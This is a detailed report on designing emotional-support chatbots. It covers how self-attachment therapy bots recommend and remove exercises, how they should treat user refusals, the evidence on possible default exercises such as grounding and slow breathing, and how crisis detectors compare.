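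The bot also picks some exercises at random. People who tested the all-rules version had found its suggestions too rigid, and some exercises never came up. Alazraki made the bot add up to four random exercises whenever the list has fewer than four, drawing them from a pool meant to strengthen positive emotions. This fixed the rigidity but annoyed at least one volunteer, who thought some suggestions had been added at random and did not fit. Protocol 1 (cuddling or playing with the imagined child) and Protocol 5 (singing love songs to it) were also reported in feedback as odd responses to a "yes" about personal life. The table lists only Protocols 13 and 17 for that answer, so the other two were probably random additions.

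None of the seven questions is about money, work, illness or exams. The user with the rent problem described it in the first message, but the bot still asked about victimhood and control. After Protocol 11, the user chose "I feel worse" and declined another exercise, and the bot said goodbye.

### How the list runs empty

The bot also takes exercises away. Before recommending Protocol 6 or 11, the 2021 version asks whether a recent attempt brought back unmanageable emotions. In the bilingual version, Law and colleagues describe a broader set of removals: the bot drops exercises that caused the user an adverse reaction, exercises that did not work, and any exercise that the user declines, which stays off the list for the rest of the session. In set notation, the bot can offer

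(E ∪ Q ∪ R) \ (A ∪ I ∪ D)

where E holds the exercises from the earlier questions, Q those from the seven questions and R the random additions, while A, I and D hold the exercises that caused adverse reactions, were ineffective or met with a refusal.

Suppose Protocol 11 has upset a user before and the earlier questions contribute nothing else, so E is empty. Seven "no" answers make Q = {13}, and R adds at most four more protocols, so the list has at most five. The user can therefore exhaust it with five refusals at most. Without the random additions, one refusal would be enough.

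Each removal is sensible by itself, and it would be reckless to offer an exercise again after it has brought back overwhelming memories. But together the removals leave the fewest options to the people who have had the worst experiences, so the developer needs a rule for when no exercises are left. Otherwise the program may show a blank menu or jump to its farewell.

Two smaller problems can bring back an exercise the user has declined. A "no" to one of the seven questions can put Protocol 13 back on the list, unless the program removes declined exercises last. The bilingual bot also does not store conversations after a session ends, so an exercise that a user firmly declined on Monday may come up again on Tuesday. A bot could avoid this by storing only the numbers of the declined exercises, with the user's permission.

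### What a "no" can mean

A user who says "no" to "Do you feel that you are trying to control someone?" means that the question doesn't apply to them. A user who turns down Protocol 13 may not like that exercise, perhaps because laughing at a picture seems absurd after a bereavement. A user who says "no" when the bot offers another exercise probably doesn't want any.

The SAT bots confuse these answers in opposite ways. The 2021 bot treats "this question does not apply" as grounds for recommending Protocol 13. The 2026 flow treats a refusal of the first exercise as a refusal of all exercises and moves to the closing phase. Better language recognition alone will not solve this, because detecting a refusal does not show what the user has refused. The system that Elahimanesh and colleagues built in 2026 can already detect refusals using more than 40 Farsi patterns for "yes" and "no", and their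 2023 Farsi bot can do so by looking for combinations of keywords.

Users sometimes say no because of how a question is worded. One volunteer in the 2021 trial declined a request for more information because they thought it would require typing, and then got suggestions that seemed irrelevant. Wording could also make the bot misread answers to the question about other viewpoints. In Alazraki's list of basic lines, the question is whether the user has considered other viewpoints, but in the rule table it is whether the user may have failed to consider them. If a rewritten version kept the first phrasing, the bot would interpret every answer as its opposite.

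Embarrassment is another likely cause. Edalat (2017), who devised the therapy, warns in *Self-attachment* that the exercises "may at first seem strange and childish". A person on a train may refuse to sing aloud to a childhood photo but be willing to do it at home, so the bot would do better to offer a silent exercise than to conclude that the user rejects help.

The simplest remedy is to replace the plain "no" option under each suggestion with "Something different", "No exercise today", "I'd rather talk about it" and "I want to talk to a person". If someone types "no" anyway, the bot can ask once whether they would like a different exercise or none. If the answer is still unclear, the bot should assume none, because giving an unwanted exercise is harder to excuse than leaving out one the user can still ask for.

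### Why people reject good advice

Some refusals have little to do with the exercise. *The Rejection of Advice* (Jefferson and Lee, 1981) compares two kinds of talk through close analysis of recorded conversations. In a troubles-telling, one person describes a difficulty and the other focuses on the teller and their experience. In a service encounter, such as a visit to a repair shop, both focus on the problem and how to fix it. Advice belongs to the service encounter. Giving it during a troubles-telling turns the teller into a client, and tellers often reject even sound advice because accepting it would end the telling.

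An emotional-support bot tends to mix two conflicting kinds of conversation. Asking "How are you feeling?" invites users to talk about their troubles, but a few turns later they are answering yes-or-no questions and choosing from a list, as at a service desk. Someone who turns down five exercises in a row under these conditions might have turned down any five, and would probably turn down a sixth too.

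Jefferson and Lee studied conversations between people, and users may expect less from a program. But their account fits a comment from a volunteer in the 2021 trial, who wanted the bot to ask more detailed questions before suggesting anything, because the impression that someone is listening matters "regardless of how much of the users' answers are actually used". Developers could test the idea by giving half their users two or three more turns to talk before the first suggestion and comparing how many in each group accept it.

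MYLO (Manage Your Life Online), an Australian chatbot, avoids the problem because it doesn't suggest exercises. It is rule-based, like the early SAT bots, but it asks questions to help users explore their problems. In *A Rule-Based Conversational Agent for Mental Health and Well-Being in Young People*, Wrightson-Hester, Anderson and colleagues (2025) gave it to 24 young people in Western Australia who had experienced anxiety or depression. Over four weeks, distress about their problems fell by 1.07 standard deviations, a large change, and anxiety fell by 0.41.

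The study had no comparison group, and people who join a study when they feel bad often improve anyway, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from MYLO. Participants also liked the conversations less than users in an earlier study had. The earlier study ended in November 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the later participants said they had expected MYLO to work like ChatGPT. Scripted questions can keep a user talking, but people who have used an LLM will notice that the script does not follow what they say. MYLO does show that an emotional-support bot can do something other than offer exercises, even without an LLM.

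### Five ways to set the default

A developer can choose one default exercise and keep it. A fixed default is predictable, so clinicians can check every word of it and researchers can study its effects knowing which exercise people received. But it will suit some users badly, and it is useless to anyone who has already declined it.

A short menu gives users more control. One volunteer missed being able to choose an exercise outside the recommendations, as the all-rules SAT bot had allowed, and suggested that the bot learn from those choices. But with a menu, someone who has just rejected several options has to make another decision. Two or three clearly different items, such as relaxing the muscles, writing something down and looking at something outdoors, are easier to choose from than five variations on talking to one's childhood self.

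The exercise that users accept most often seems an obvious candidate, but acceptance is not benefit. Imagine that a bot offers each of three exercises to 100 people:

| Exercise | Accept it | Feel better, of those who accept | Feel better, of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30% | 18 |
| B | 40 | 60% | 24 |
| C | 10 | 90% | 9 |

Exercise A is the most popular and C works best for those who try it, but B helps the most people. A default should therefore maximise the product of the two rates, with a deduction for harm. If *a* is the share who accept, *b* the share of those who feel better, *h* the share who feel worse, and *w* how bad feeling worse is compared with how good feeling better is, the value of an offer is

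V = a(b − wh)

Suppose A makes nobody feel worse, B makes 15% of the people who do it feel worse, and the developer gives feeling worse three times the weight of feeling better (w = 3). B's value then falls from 0.24 to 0.06, so A, at 0.18, becomes the better default.

#### Learning from feedback

A bandit algorithm estimates such values while the bot is running. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine, because the problem resembles choosing between machines with unknown payouts. The algorithm must balance offering exercises that have worked so far against trying those with little data.

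In one common version, Thompson sampling, the program counts how often each exercise has succeeded (*s*) and failed (*f*). Before each offer, it draws a random number for every exercise from a Beta(s + 1, f + 1) distribution, a curve that centres near the observed success rate and narrows as evidence builds up. It then offers the exercise with the highest number. If one exercise has 8 successes and 4 failures and another is untried, about 36% of these upset users would be offered the untried one. The algorithm learns from such offers, but they expose users to exercises with no record, so clinicians should approve everything in the pool before the algorithm starts.

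The developer must also decide how to count refusals. If the algorithm counts a refusal as a failure, it learns each exercise's success rate among everyone offered it (the last column of the table) and settles on B. If it ignores refusals, it learns the success rate only among people who accept the exercise (the column before that) and settles on C, which nine in ten people turn down.

Users' feedback can be misleading. The 2021 SAT bot did not accept "no change" as an answer, though Alazraki and colleagues now recommend accepting it. One volunteer noticed that the bot often followed its question with something like "I hope you feel better", which pushes people to answer politely, and an algorithm would then learn from those polite answers. Edalat expects SAT to work through months of daily repetition, so rewarding immediate relief may favour pleasant exercises over useful ones.

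*PopTherapy* (Paredes et al., 2014), an early four-week study, used an algorithm to choose short stress-management activities on smartphones. The algorithm learned to match activities to people and their circumstances. Participants reported fewer symptoms of depression. Those who had to take the algorithm's recommendation tended to adopt more constructive ways of coping than those who could choose something else, which is weak evidence against offering a menu.

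Later work has produced better evidence in easier settings. Ameko and colleagues (2020) tested bandit algorithms on records from 114 socially anxious people. The algorithms chose strategies for managing emotions better than simpler methods did, but nobody in the study received the recommendations. In the DIAMANTE trial (2024), a learning algorithm chose text messages that encouraged people with diabetes and depression to walk, and their step counts rose more than those of people who received random messages. Steps are easier to measure than comfort, because a phone can count them automatically while a support bot must rely on what users report.

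#### Letting an LLM choose

In the 2026 SAT system, rules first narrow the 27 exercises to those that suit the user's stage of practice and day in the eight-day programme. The LLM then picks one based on the user's current emotion and a summary of earlier conversations, and writes a personalised version of it.

With this method, the LLM chooses the exercise that seems to fit the conversation best. It could have recognised that the user's problem was rent. But an exercise that fits the conversation may not help the user either, and the 2026 trial cannot separate the effect of the selection from that of the system's other features. Rewriting the exercise also means that the user receives text no clinician has checked. The rules are flawed too, because they advance the programme by the calendar, whether or not the user turns up. Someone who tries the bot on the first day and returns on the eighth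 may get advanced exercises without having practised the basic ones.

A developer who copies this design should remove declined exercises from the list before the LLM receives it, so that the LLM cannot recommend them. For a small service, a short, clinician-approved menu is probably the best choice. A bandit algorithm needs far more feedback than a few dozen users can give, and the service can use the menu to collect that feedback in the meantime.

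### Whether to have a default at all

People who feel awful may not want to weigh up options, and a default exercise spares them the effort. It also gives the bot something to offer when no exercise matches its rules. In many flowcharts, the bot would otherwise say goodbye at that point. Nick Jacobson, who leads the development of the generative mental health chatbot Therabot at Dartmouth, makes a related argument in an interview with Hepburn for the podcast CrisisTalk. Because some people will not accept more intensive care, he would "rather not withhold a resource that they are willing to engage with".

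However, if a person has refused every suggestion, offering one more exercise makes the bot seem to have ignored those refusals. It also takes time that the user could have spent reaching a human. When the BBC's tester, posing as an abused child, mentioned being scared, Woebot suggested rewriting the negative thought. A default exercise that appears whenever the bot has no better match could easily repeat that mistake.

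Defenders of default exercises can argue that the problem is how bots present them. A bot can offer the exercise once, say that skipping it is fine, and show how to reach a human on the same screen. That answers much of the objection about delay, but even an optional exercise implies that an exercise is the right kind of help, which it may not be for someone who cannot pay the rent.

Which side is right depends largely on what the user has refused. If someone has turned down Protocols 13, 5 and 1 because they all involve laughing, singing or an imaginary child, a plain relaxation exercise is a reasonable next offer. If someone has said they want no exercise, there is no good reason to offer a default one. Jacobson's argument does not apply in that case, because it concerns help that people are willing to use.

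### When to listen, stop or offer a person

Listening is the better default when users keep returning to what happened or choose "I'd rather talk about it". A rule-based bot can listen in a limited way by asking open questions, as MYLO does, such as "What bothers you most about it?" or "What would you like to be different?" It should not claim to understand the answers. A few questions are enough, and the bot can then ask whether the user wants to try an exercise, talk to a person or do neither.

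If the user wants no exercise and no conversation, the bot should stop offering them. It can reply, "That's fine. You can come back whenever you like," with contact details for human help underneath. It should not ask whether the user is sure or send a reminder an hour later.

The bot should offer human help when an exercise has made the user feel worse, when earlier exercises have brought back feelings the user could not manage, or when no exercises are left on the list. If the list is empty because the user disliked all five exercises, the bot can simply mention human help, but if exercises were removed after bad reactions, it should clearly recommend it. Edalat advises that people who struggle to feel compassion for their inner child because their image of it is so negative may need a therapist to show them what compassion looks like before they try SAT alone. The bot should not offer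 these users another self-help exercise from the same list, even a well-chosen one.

The chatbot must also check a user's refusals for signs of a crisis. If a user says "No, there's no point any more," it should not respond by offering another exercise.

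## Whether common default exercises are safe and helpful

A chatbot gives a default exercise to the users it has the least information about. That information may not include whether they are anxious, scared or sad, have asthma, or experienced trauma as children. No exercise will suit everyone, so developers should first look for one that nearly all users can tolerate, then consider how much it helps.

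### Six tests

A reasonable default should pass these tests:

- It takes five minutes or less.
- The user can stop at any moment without feeling worse for having stopped.
- It does not ask the user to recall a painful event.
- It needs no equipment, photographs or private room.
- It carries little physical risk.
- There is some evidence that a single use helps.

The last test is the hardest to pass because most trials measure people after weeks of practice, while someone given a default exercise may do it once and never come back.

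Protocol 13, the vase picture that the 2021 SAT bot offers after every "no", does fairly well on the first five tests, but it involves laughing victoriously, which few people will do in a public place such as a bus. Other SAT exercises would make bad defaults. According to Alazraki's summary, users doing Protocol 6 picture their childhood self going through a painful event in as much detail as possible. In Protocol 18, they remember bad experiences while reading a passage of Nietzsche aloud and laughing.

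### Slow breathing

In the usual slow-breathing exercise, the user takes about six breaths a minute, half the normal rate or less. *Effect of breathwork on stress and mental health* (Fincham, Strauss and colleagues, 2023) pooled randomised trials of breathing exercises, most of them slow. Compared with groups that did no breathing exercise, participants' stress was 0.35 standard deviations lower (12 trials, 785 adults), their anxiety 0.32 lower (20 trials) and their depressive symptoms 0.40 lower (18 trials). These are small to medium effects. None of the 12 stress trials had a low risk of bias, and even the shortest involved about 80 minutes of practice in total, so they provide little evidence about the effect of a single five-minute session in an app.

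People who practise a calming routine every day and expect it to work may feel better whatever the routine is. Fincham, Strauss and Cavanagh (2023) tested this in *Effect of coherent breathing on mental health and wellbeing* by giving 400 adults breathing recordings that differed only in pace. Half breathed 5.5 times a minute and half 12 times, for about ten minutes a day over four weeks. On a stress scale from 0 to 42, the slow group's score fell from 15.7 to 12.7 and the other group's from 15.6 to 12.6. Anxiety and depression also fell about equally in both groups.

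Steady breathing may help at either speed, or both groups might have improved without it. The trial had no third group that did nothing, so it is unclear which explanation is right. Either way, a bot should not tell users that six breaths a minute is especially effective.

Yilmaz Balban, Neri and colleagues (2023), in *Brief structured respiration practices enhance mood and reduce physiological arousal*, came closer to a bot's situation, because they measured mood just before and just after each five-minute session. Their 108 participants, mostly from a psychology class at Stanford, practised daily for four weeks. On an anxiety scale from 20 to 80, the average drop per session was:

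| Exercise | Drop in anxiety |
|---|---|
| Mindfulness meditation | 4.0 |
| Cyclic sighing (two breaths in, one long breath out) | 3.9 |
| Box breathing (equal breaths and pauses) | 3.8 |
| Fast, deep breathing with breath-holding | 1.8 |

Positive mood was the only measure on which the breathing groups improved more than the mindfulness group. The study had no group that simply rested, so part of each drop may come from sitting down for five minutes.

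Studies of single sessions disagree. In *Slow-paced breathing reduces anxiety and enhances midfrontal alpha asymmetry*, a 2025 experiment, participants scored 36.3 on the same kind of anxiety scale after slow breathing and 40.9 after breathing at a normal rate. They were still less anxious after looking at upsetting pictures, which is the closest any of these breathing studies came to testing fear. In *Emotional Intelligence Training*, by contrast, the 61 participants felt more stressed and were in a less pleasant mood after five minutes of slow breathing. The suggested explanation is that slow breathing can feel like breathlessness until people get used to it. If so, a default exercise is most likely to be unpleasant for beginners, who are also the people most likely to receive one.

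Slowing the breath moderately may be enough to help users relax. In *Lower breathing frequencies in personalized slow-paced breathing enhance relaxation and reduce arousal* (Moebus, Spitschan and Ehrlenspiel, 2026), 42 students breathed at 40%, 60% and 80% of their own normal rate. Their relaxation scores averaged 37.9, 38.1 and 34.3 on a scale from 10 to 50, so roughly nine breaths a minute (60%) relaxed them as much as roughly six (40%). Students with more symptoms of anxiety or depression reported more stress after the sessions, but they may have arrived more stressed.

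A few of these students felt dizzy or short of breath. In the 400-person trial, among participants who answered a question about their experience, 6% of the slow group and 7% of the other group described it negatively. The figure in the Stanford study was 10%. Yilmaz Balban and colleagues excluded people with heart disease, psychosis or suicidal thoughts, among others, but a public bot usually doesn't screen its users. It should leave out breath-holding, let users set their own pace, and tell them to breathe normally if they feel dizzy or uncomfortable.

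### Grounding and brief mindfulness

In a grounding exercise, the user turns their attention to their surroundings, and might name five things they can see and three they can hear. In a brief mindfulness exercise, the user typically notices their breathing without changing it, and returns to it when their mind wanders.

*Doing What Matters in Times of Stress*, the World Health Organization's illustrated 2020 guide, begins with grounding. The guide grew out of Self-Help Plus, a group course with recorded sessions. Tol and colleagues (2020) tested the course with 694 South Sudanese refugee women in Uganda and found that it reduced distress by about a quarter of a standard deviation three months later. The trial is good evidence for the course, but it cannot show what grounding does on its own, let alone the first time someone tries it.

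Schwerdtfeger, Tatschl and Rominger (2025), in *Effectiveness of 2 Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for Reducing Stress*, tested much shorter exercises in daily life. Phones prompted healthy young adults to stop for one minute. In the first study, 60 people breathed slowly, and their average stress fell from 2.23 to 2.11 on a scale from 1 to 5. In the second, 50 people either watched their breath or focused on a nearby object, which is close to grounding. Their average stress fell from 1.91 to 1.84. The two exercises worked about equally well and also slightly reduced brooding. Many users would not notice changes this small, and the participants may have felt better after any one-minute pause.

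Meditation can have unwanted effects. *Adverse Events in Meditation Practices and Meditation-Based Therapies* (Farias et al., 2020) reviewed 83 studies and estimated that about 8% of meditators had them, most often anxiety or depression. The rate was about 4% in experiments and 33% in observational studies, so the estimate depends heavily on whom researchers ask and how. Many of these people meditated far more than a chatbot would ask users to, and a few minutes is probably much less risky.

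Grounding may have an advantage for anxious or scared users because it does not ask them to concentrate on a racing heart or tight chest. However, the phone study found no such advantage in people without mental disorders.

### Muscle relaxation

In progressive muscle relaxation, the user tenses one muscle group for a few seconds, relaxes it, and moves on to the next. It needs no equipment, and users can skip any part of the body that hurts. *Relaxation Training for Anxiety* (Manzoni et al., 2008) pooled 27 studies of this and similar methods and found that training reduced anxiety by about half a standard deviation. Most participants had practised over several sessions.

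Some people become more anxious when they try to relax. Heide and Borkovec (1983), in *Relaxation-Induced Anxiety*, gave 14 people who suffered from general tension one session each of muscle relaxation and mantra meditation. About 31% said muscle relaxation had made them more tense, and 54% said the same of meditation. With so few participants, these percentages could be far from the true rates. But the participants were more like the users of a support bot than Stanford students are.

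*The Paradox of Relaxation Training* (Kim and Newman, 2019) offers a partial explanation. People with generalised anxiety disorder tend to be sensitive to sudden shifts from calm to distress, and some may prefer to stay tense so that bad news cannot catch them off guard. A bot that insists they relax asks them to give up what feels like protection. It would do better to describe the movements without promising calm.

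In SAT's own muscle exercise, Protocol 8, users also imagine interacting lovingly with their childhood self. A developer who wants to use this exercise as a default should remove that part.

### Small planned activities

A chatbot can also help the user choose a small activity, such as washing a cup, texting a friend or walking round the block, and decide when to do it. This exercise comes from behavioural activation, a treatment for depression that helps people return to activities they value or enjoy, so it is the most natural choice for sad users.

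Planning activities also has unusually good evidence from a single automated session. Schleider and colleagues (2022) randomised 2,452 US adolescents with symptoms of depression to one of three online programmes. Three months later, those taught to plan activities had fewer symptoms than those only encouraged to share their feelings. The difference was 0.18 standard deviations, slightly below the usual threshold for a small effect. A second active programme, which taught that people can change, did about as well. The sessions took up to half an hour, so the result does not show that a two-minute version would work.

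The evidence for immediate relief is weaker. In *Examining the impact of combining yoga-based breathing techniques with short-bouts of walking*, Yaremenko, Greenslade and colleagues (2026) note that a single bout of exercise can reduce anxiety but that little is known about short walks. In two pilot trials, with 37 and 47 people, they compared walking with and without a breathing pattern. Everyone walked, so the trials cannot show whether walking is better than not walking.

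Motivation is another problem. One volunteer in Alazraki's trial doubted that a depressed person would have the energy to go away, do an exercise and come back to report on it. The default activity should therefore be very small and possible indoors. A bot should not suggest a walk to someone writing at two in the morning, or a call to a relative who may be causing the trouble.

### Imagery of the childhood self

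Law and colleagues acknowledge that SAT's imagery can trigger strong emotions in people with childhood trauma. As a safeguard, they let users decline an exercise. They also state that the bot is not equipped to treat serious conditions, such as severe depression, unless a human therapist is also treating the patient.

Letting users decline an exercise helps only if they can guess how they will react to it. The 2021 bot's question about recent attempts at Protocols 6 and 11 has a similar weakness. A first-time user can only answer "no", so the question protects only people who have already had a bad experience.

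Neither SAT paper reports how often the imagery causes distress, and a low rate among their non-clinical volunteers would not have been very reassuring. A user who stops halfway may be left picturing an unhappy child without the comfort that should follow. Chatbots can offer childhood imagery to people who know what it involves, but should not make it a default exercise.

### Choosing among them

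| Exercise | Mainly studied for | Evidence from one short use | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow breathing | Stress, anxiety, depression | Mixed | Dizziness, breathlessness |
| Grounding | Stress | Tiny improvement, no resting group | May do very little |
| Muscle relaxation | Anxiety | Mixed | Some tense people feel worse |
| Brief mindfulness | Anxiety, stress | Small improvement, no resting group | Draws attention to unpleasant sensations |
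| Small planned activity | Depression | Untested at two minutes | Needs energy and a safe place |
| Childhood imagery | Emotional disorders | None reported for SAT | Memories of trauma |

Grounding looks like the best first default, mainly because it is unlikely to cause harm. The evidence that it helps is weak, but it is still a sensible choice when the bot has almost no information about the user. Slow breathing at a comfortable pace is a good second option. If the user is known to be sad, a small activity fits better.

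Fear is the hardest state to cover with a default exercise, because the trials mostly measured stress and general anxiety in participants who were not in danger. If a user is scared of someone in the house, the bot should help them reach a person who can help before it offers any exercise, because calming down is not their main need.

### Exercises for people with suicidal thoughts

A very large trial gives reason to doubt that self-help exercises are always harmless. In *Effect of offering care management or online dialectical behavior therapy skills training*, Simon, Shortreed and colleagues (2022) randomised 18,882 outpatients in four US health systems who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts. One group received usual care, a second was also offered care management, and a third was also offered a short online course in skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment originally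 developed for people at high risk of suicide. The course covered mindfulness, mindfulness of the current emotion, acting against an emotional urge, and paced breathing. Two or three of these would be normal on a support bot's menu.

Over 18 months, 3.9% of the people offered the course harmed themselves, fatally or not, compared with 3.1% of those in usual care. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates over time, was 1.29 (97.5% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.64). Under a broader definition of self-harm, the ratio was 1.17, and the interval (0.97 to 1.41) included 1, which would mean no effect. Care management made no clear difference.

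The increase may be partly chance, since the first interval only just excludes 1. SPRC's *Outreach Programs vs. Usual Care for Self-Harm Prevention* notes that few participants engaged much with the programmes. Some people may also have felt let down when they asked for help and received an online course. The trial's results are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

The trial's protocol, *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, explains that the researchers picked skills that seemed to account for the benefits of the full therapy. The choice was reasonable, but the skills did not prevent self-harm when offered without the therapists and months of treatment. According to Psychiatric News (2022), the researchers still support efforts to identify people at risk but object to these low-intensity programmes, especially for such a broad group.

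This was a course rather than a single chatbot exercise, and everyone in the trial had access to specialist care, which many of a bot's users will not have. *Single-session dialectical behavior therapy skills training versus relaxation training* (Ward-Ciesielski, Jones and colleagues, 2016) cites research suggesting that most people who die by suicide had no contact with mental health services in the year before. A bot might be the only service some of them try, which makes it more important that the bot does not let an exercise replace contact with a person. A user with suicidal thoughts may still want a grounding exercise while waiting for a call to connect, and the bot can offer one then.

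### When an exercise makes the user feel worse

In Alazraki's sample conversation about the rent, the bot gets this wrong while remaining polite. She may have typed the user's part herself, since the bot greets the user as Lisa, her own first name. The conversation is therefore better evidence about the bot's design than about a real person's distress.

Early on, the bot says it hopes the user will trust it enough "to let me know if you need help". It later asks the user to project the anxious feeling onto their childhood self. The user then chooses Protocol 11, which starts the same way, and afterwards selects "I feel worse". The bot says it is sorry the exercise "hasn't helped", which understates what the user reported, and offers another. When the user declines, the bot thanks them for their time and says it hopes to meet again soon. It ends the other sample conversation in much the same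 way, after a happy user reports feeling better.

So the user has reported getting worse, and the program has treated this as a reason to recommend a different product. A safer bot would do the following:

1. **Ask without steering.** "How do you feel now, compared with before?" The answers should include "better", "about the same", "a bit worse" and "much worse", with a text box for anything else. "About the same" is a normal result, and the bot can offer one alternative.
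2. **Stop the exercise.** After either "worse" answer, the bot says something like "I'm sorry that made things worse. Let's leave it there." It should not suggest that the user did it wrongly or should push through. A stop button must also be on the screen during the exercise, because someone in distress should not have to finish before reporting it.
3. **Check for a crisis.** The bot does this even if nothing earlier in the conversation raised concern, because the exercise may have brought up something new.
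4. **Offer a person.** The contact details stay on the screen if the user declines everything else, and the farewell comes after them.
5. **Record the reaction.** If the user has agreed to let the bot remember declined exercises, it adds this one along with the answer, and it holds back similar exercises too. Someone whom Protocol 11 has upset should not get Protocol 6.

Developers can also use these records to compare possible defaults by the share of users who feel worse, but small samples leave that share uncertain. If the true share is *h*, the chance that none of *n* users reports feeling worse is (1 − h)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *h* gives an upper limit of roughly 3/*n*. If none of 16 users reports feeling worse, the true share could still be about 17%. It takes about 300 users with no such reports to be reasonably confident that the share is below 1%.

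Even 300 reports of no harm can be misleading if the people who felt worst closed the app without answering. The bot should also count how many users start each exercise but never answer the question afterwards. If far more users drop out after starting one exercise than the others, the developer should stop using it as a default until someone has found out why.

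## Detecting that a user is in crisis

A rule-based bot tends to treat whatever the user types as the expected answer, as Wysa did in the BBC's test. A crisis check, which scans for signs of serious danger, therefore has to run on each message before any other rule.

The crisis check should also cover messages that designers may not think of as conversation. In the SAT flow, a user could disclose abuse in the box for their first name, in place of a menu choice, or halfway through an exercise. Each menu answer should be checked together with its question, because "Yes" can't be recognized as a warning sign without a question such as "Have you wished you were dead?"

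A message to a chatbot may be the only warning some users give. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports the death of a 29-year-old woman who had confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend.

The check must also finish before the bot replies. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) describes Sona, a generative chatbot whose separate detector read each transcript only after the conversation had ended. Sona had its own instructions for responding to disclosures during the conversation. A rule-based bot that ran its check only afterwards would continue its exercise after a disclosure.

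A workable order for each message is:

1. The crisis check reads the message, the bot's last question and the recent conversation.
2. If it finds signs of danger, the bot pauses the flow and responds to them.
3. If it finds none, the bot looks for a request to stop or to talk to a human.
4. The rule for the current step then reads the message as a menu choice, an emotion or a report on an exercise.
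5. If that rule cannot use the message, the fallback begins.

A chatbot can check whether a user is in crisis with a word list, a trained classifier or a direct question to the user. Each method misses different cases, so a carefully designed bot combines them.

### Word lists

The simplest check flags any message that contains a listed word or phrase, such as "suicide" or "hurt myself". It takes very little computing power and always gives the same result for the same message, and anyone can read the list to see why it flagged a message. It works well on explicit statements.

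A keyword list can both raise false alarms and miss real crises. "This heat is killing me" and "I would never kill myself" contain alarming words but usually signal no crisis, while "everyone would manage better without me" may signal one but contains no alarming words. A list also misses misspellings, new slang and any language the designers left out. Rules that discount negated phrases help less than they seem to, because the bot should still ask about a message like "I'm not going to kill myself, but I can't do this any more."

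The closest test of this approach is *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk* (Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues, 2023), which used 5,992 conversations from SafeUT, a crisis text service in the western United States. Counsellors had rated each person's suicide risk, and every rating above the lowest counted as "higher risk". This covered 879 conversations, or about 15%. One of the study's two models was a refined kind of word list that counted words and pairs of words, giving each a weight learned from past conversations.

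The detector flagged only 40% of real crises (its sensitivity) and left 98% of harmless cases unflagged (its specificity). Its task was harder than a support bot's, because most people who contact a crisis service write about distress, and the model had to separate higher from lower risk. Still, it missed most crises despite having learned from thousands of real conversations, so a list that a developer writes quickly should not be a bot's only protection.

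### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier can use the whole sentence, so it has some chance of telling a figure of speech from a real threat. For their other model, Broadbent and colleagues took RoBERTa, the language model that identifies emotions in the 2021 SAT bot, and trained it further on 120,000 SafeUT conversations. Sensitivity rose to 62% and specificity fell to 93%.

Much of that difference may come from the models' different cutoffs for risk, since they ranked conversations by risk almost equally well. Given one higher-risk and one lower-risk conversation, RoBERTa would rank them correctly about 90% of the time and the word-counting model 88%. Some of the errors may also have been the counsellors'. Four reviewers reread 32 conversations that RoBERTa had rated as lower risk than the counsellors had, and they agreed with RoBERTa's rating for 15 of them.

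Detectors from 2025 and 2026 score much better, partly because their tests were easier. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested an LLM-based filter from the health technology company Verily on 1,800 simulated messages, half of them crises. Sensitivity was 99.0% and specificity 99.2%. But 91% of the crisis messages stated the danger outright, and the harmless half were messages such as appointment bookings and insurance questions, which are unlikely to trigger false alarms. On 794 human-written messages from an NVIDIA dataset, sensitivity was still 98.2%, but specificity fell to 85.9%, which means about 18 times as many false alarms per harmless message.

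A second, slower check can remove many false alarms. In a system from the health company Sword Health, a small classifier reads each message along with everything before it. A reasoning model then re-examines whatever the classifier flags, looking for metaphor, exaggeration and accounts of past events. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, found that the two together reached a specificity of 98% and a sensitivity of 88% on messages the team selected from the NVIDIA dataset. The Verily and Sword Health teams chose their messages differently, so the comparison is rough, but reducing false alarms seems to have led to more misses.

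Sona's detector is an LLM, Claude Opus 4.7, with written instructions. On the test set published by Glasner and colleagues, it caught all 58 conversations with active suicidal thoughts and wrongly flagged 2 of 309 harmless ones. But the harmless group excludes conversations with weaker warning signs, which a detector is most likely to get wrong.

| Detector | Tested on | Sensitivity | Specificity |
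|---|---|---|---|
| Word counting (Broadbent and colleagues) | Crisis text conversations | 40% | 98% |
| RoBERTa (Broadbent and colleagues) | Crisis text conversations | 62% | 93% |
| Verily filter (Nelson and colleagues) | Simulated messages | 99% | 99% |
| Verily filter (Nelson and colleagues) | Human-written messages | 98% | 86% |
| Sword Health (Areias and colleagues) | Human-written messages | 88% | 98% |
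| Sword Health (Areias and colleagues) | Simulated conversations | 92% | 85% |
| Sona's detector (Glasner and colleagues) | Clear-cut test conversations | 100% | 99% |

Small developers no longer have to build their own detector. Sword Health has published the MindGuard classifiers, and ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail* announces an open-source classifier from the Canadian AI institute Mila. Either would need testing on messages like those of the bot's own users, especially in languages other than English. Nelson and colleagues, for example, used only English messages. If a user writes in a language the detector hasn't been tested on, the bot should show crisis contacts immediately, because the lack of a flag is only weak evidence that the user is safe.

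### Signs spread over several messages

A user might write "I've found my dog a new home" and, ten minutes later, "I feel calm for the first time in months." Neither message is alarming alone. Glasner and colleagues list giving away possessions, sudden calm after depression, hopelessness and withdrawal from other people among the indirect signs that Sona was to watch for. When several occurred together, Sona was to ask the user directly about safety.

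The Sword Health system reads the whole conversation each time but still often reacts late. Areias and colleagues had psychologists mark the message at which danger first appeared in simulated conversations. The system eventually flagged 92% of the dangerous conversations, but only 57% of the individual messages that the psychologists considered dangerous. In 21% of the dangerous conversations, its first flag came two or more messages late. When more than one psychologist saw danger in a conversation, they picked the same message only 61% of the time.

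Liu, Peach and colleagues (2021), in *Listening to Mental Health Crisis Needs at Scale*, found that 82% of conversations on the British text line Shout were too long for the standard classifiers of the time, which could process only 512 words. LLMs can process far more text, but OpenAI still describes recognising risk that emerges over time as "a difficult, long-term challenge".

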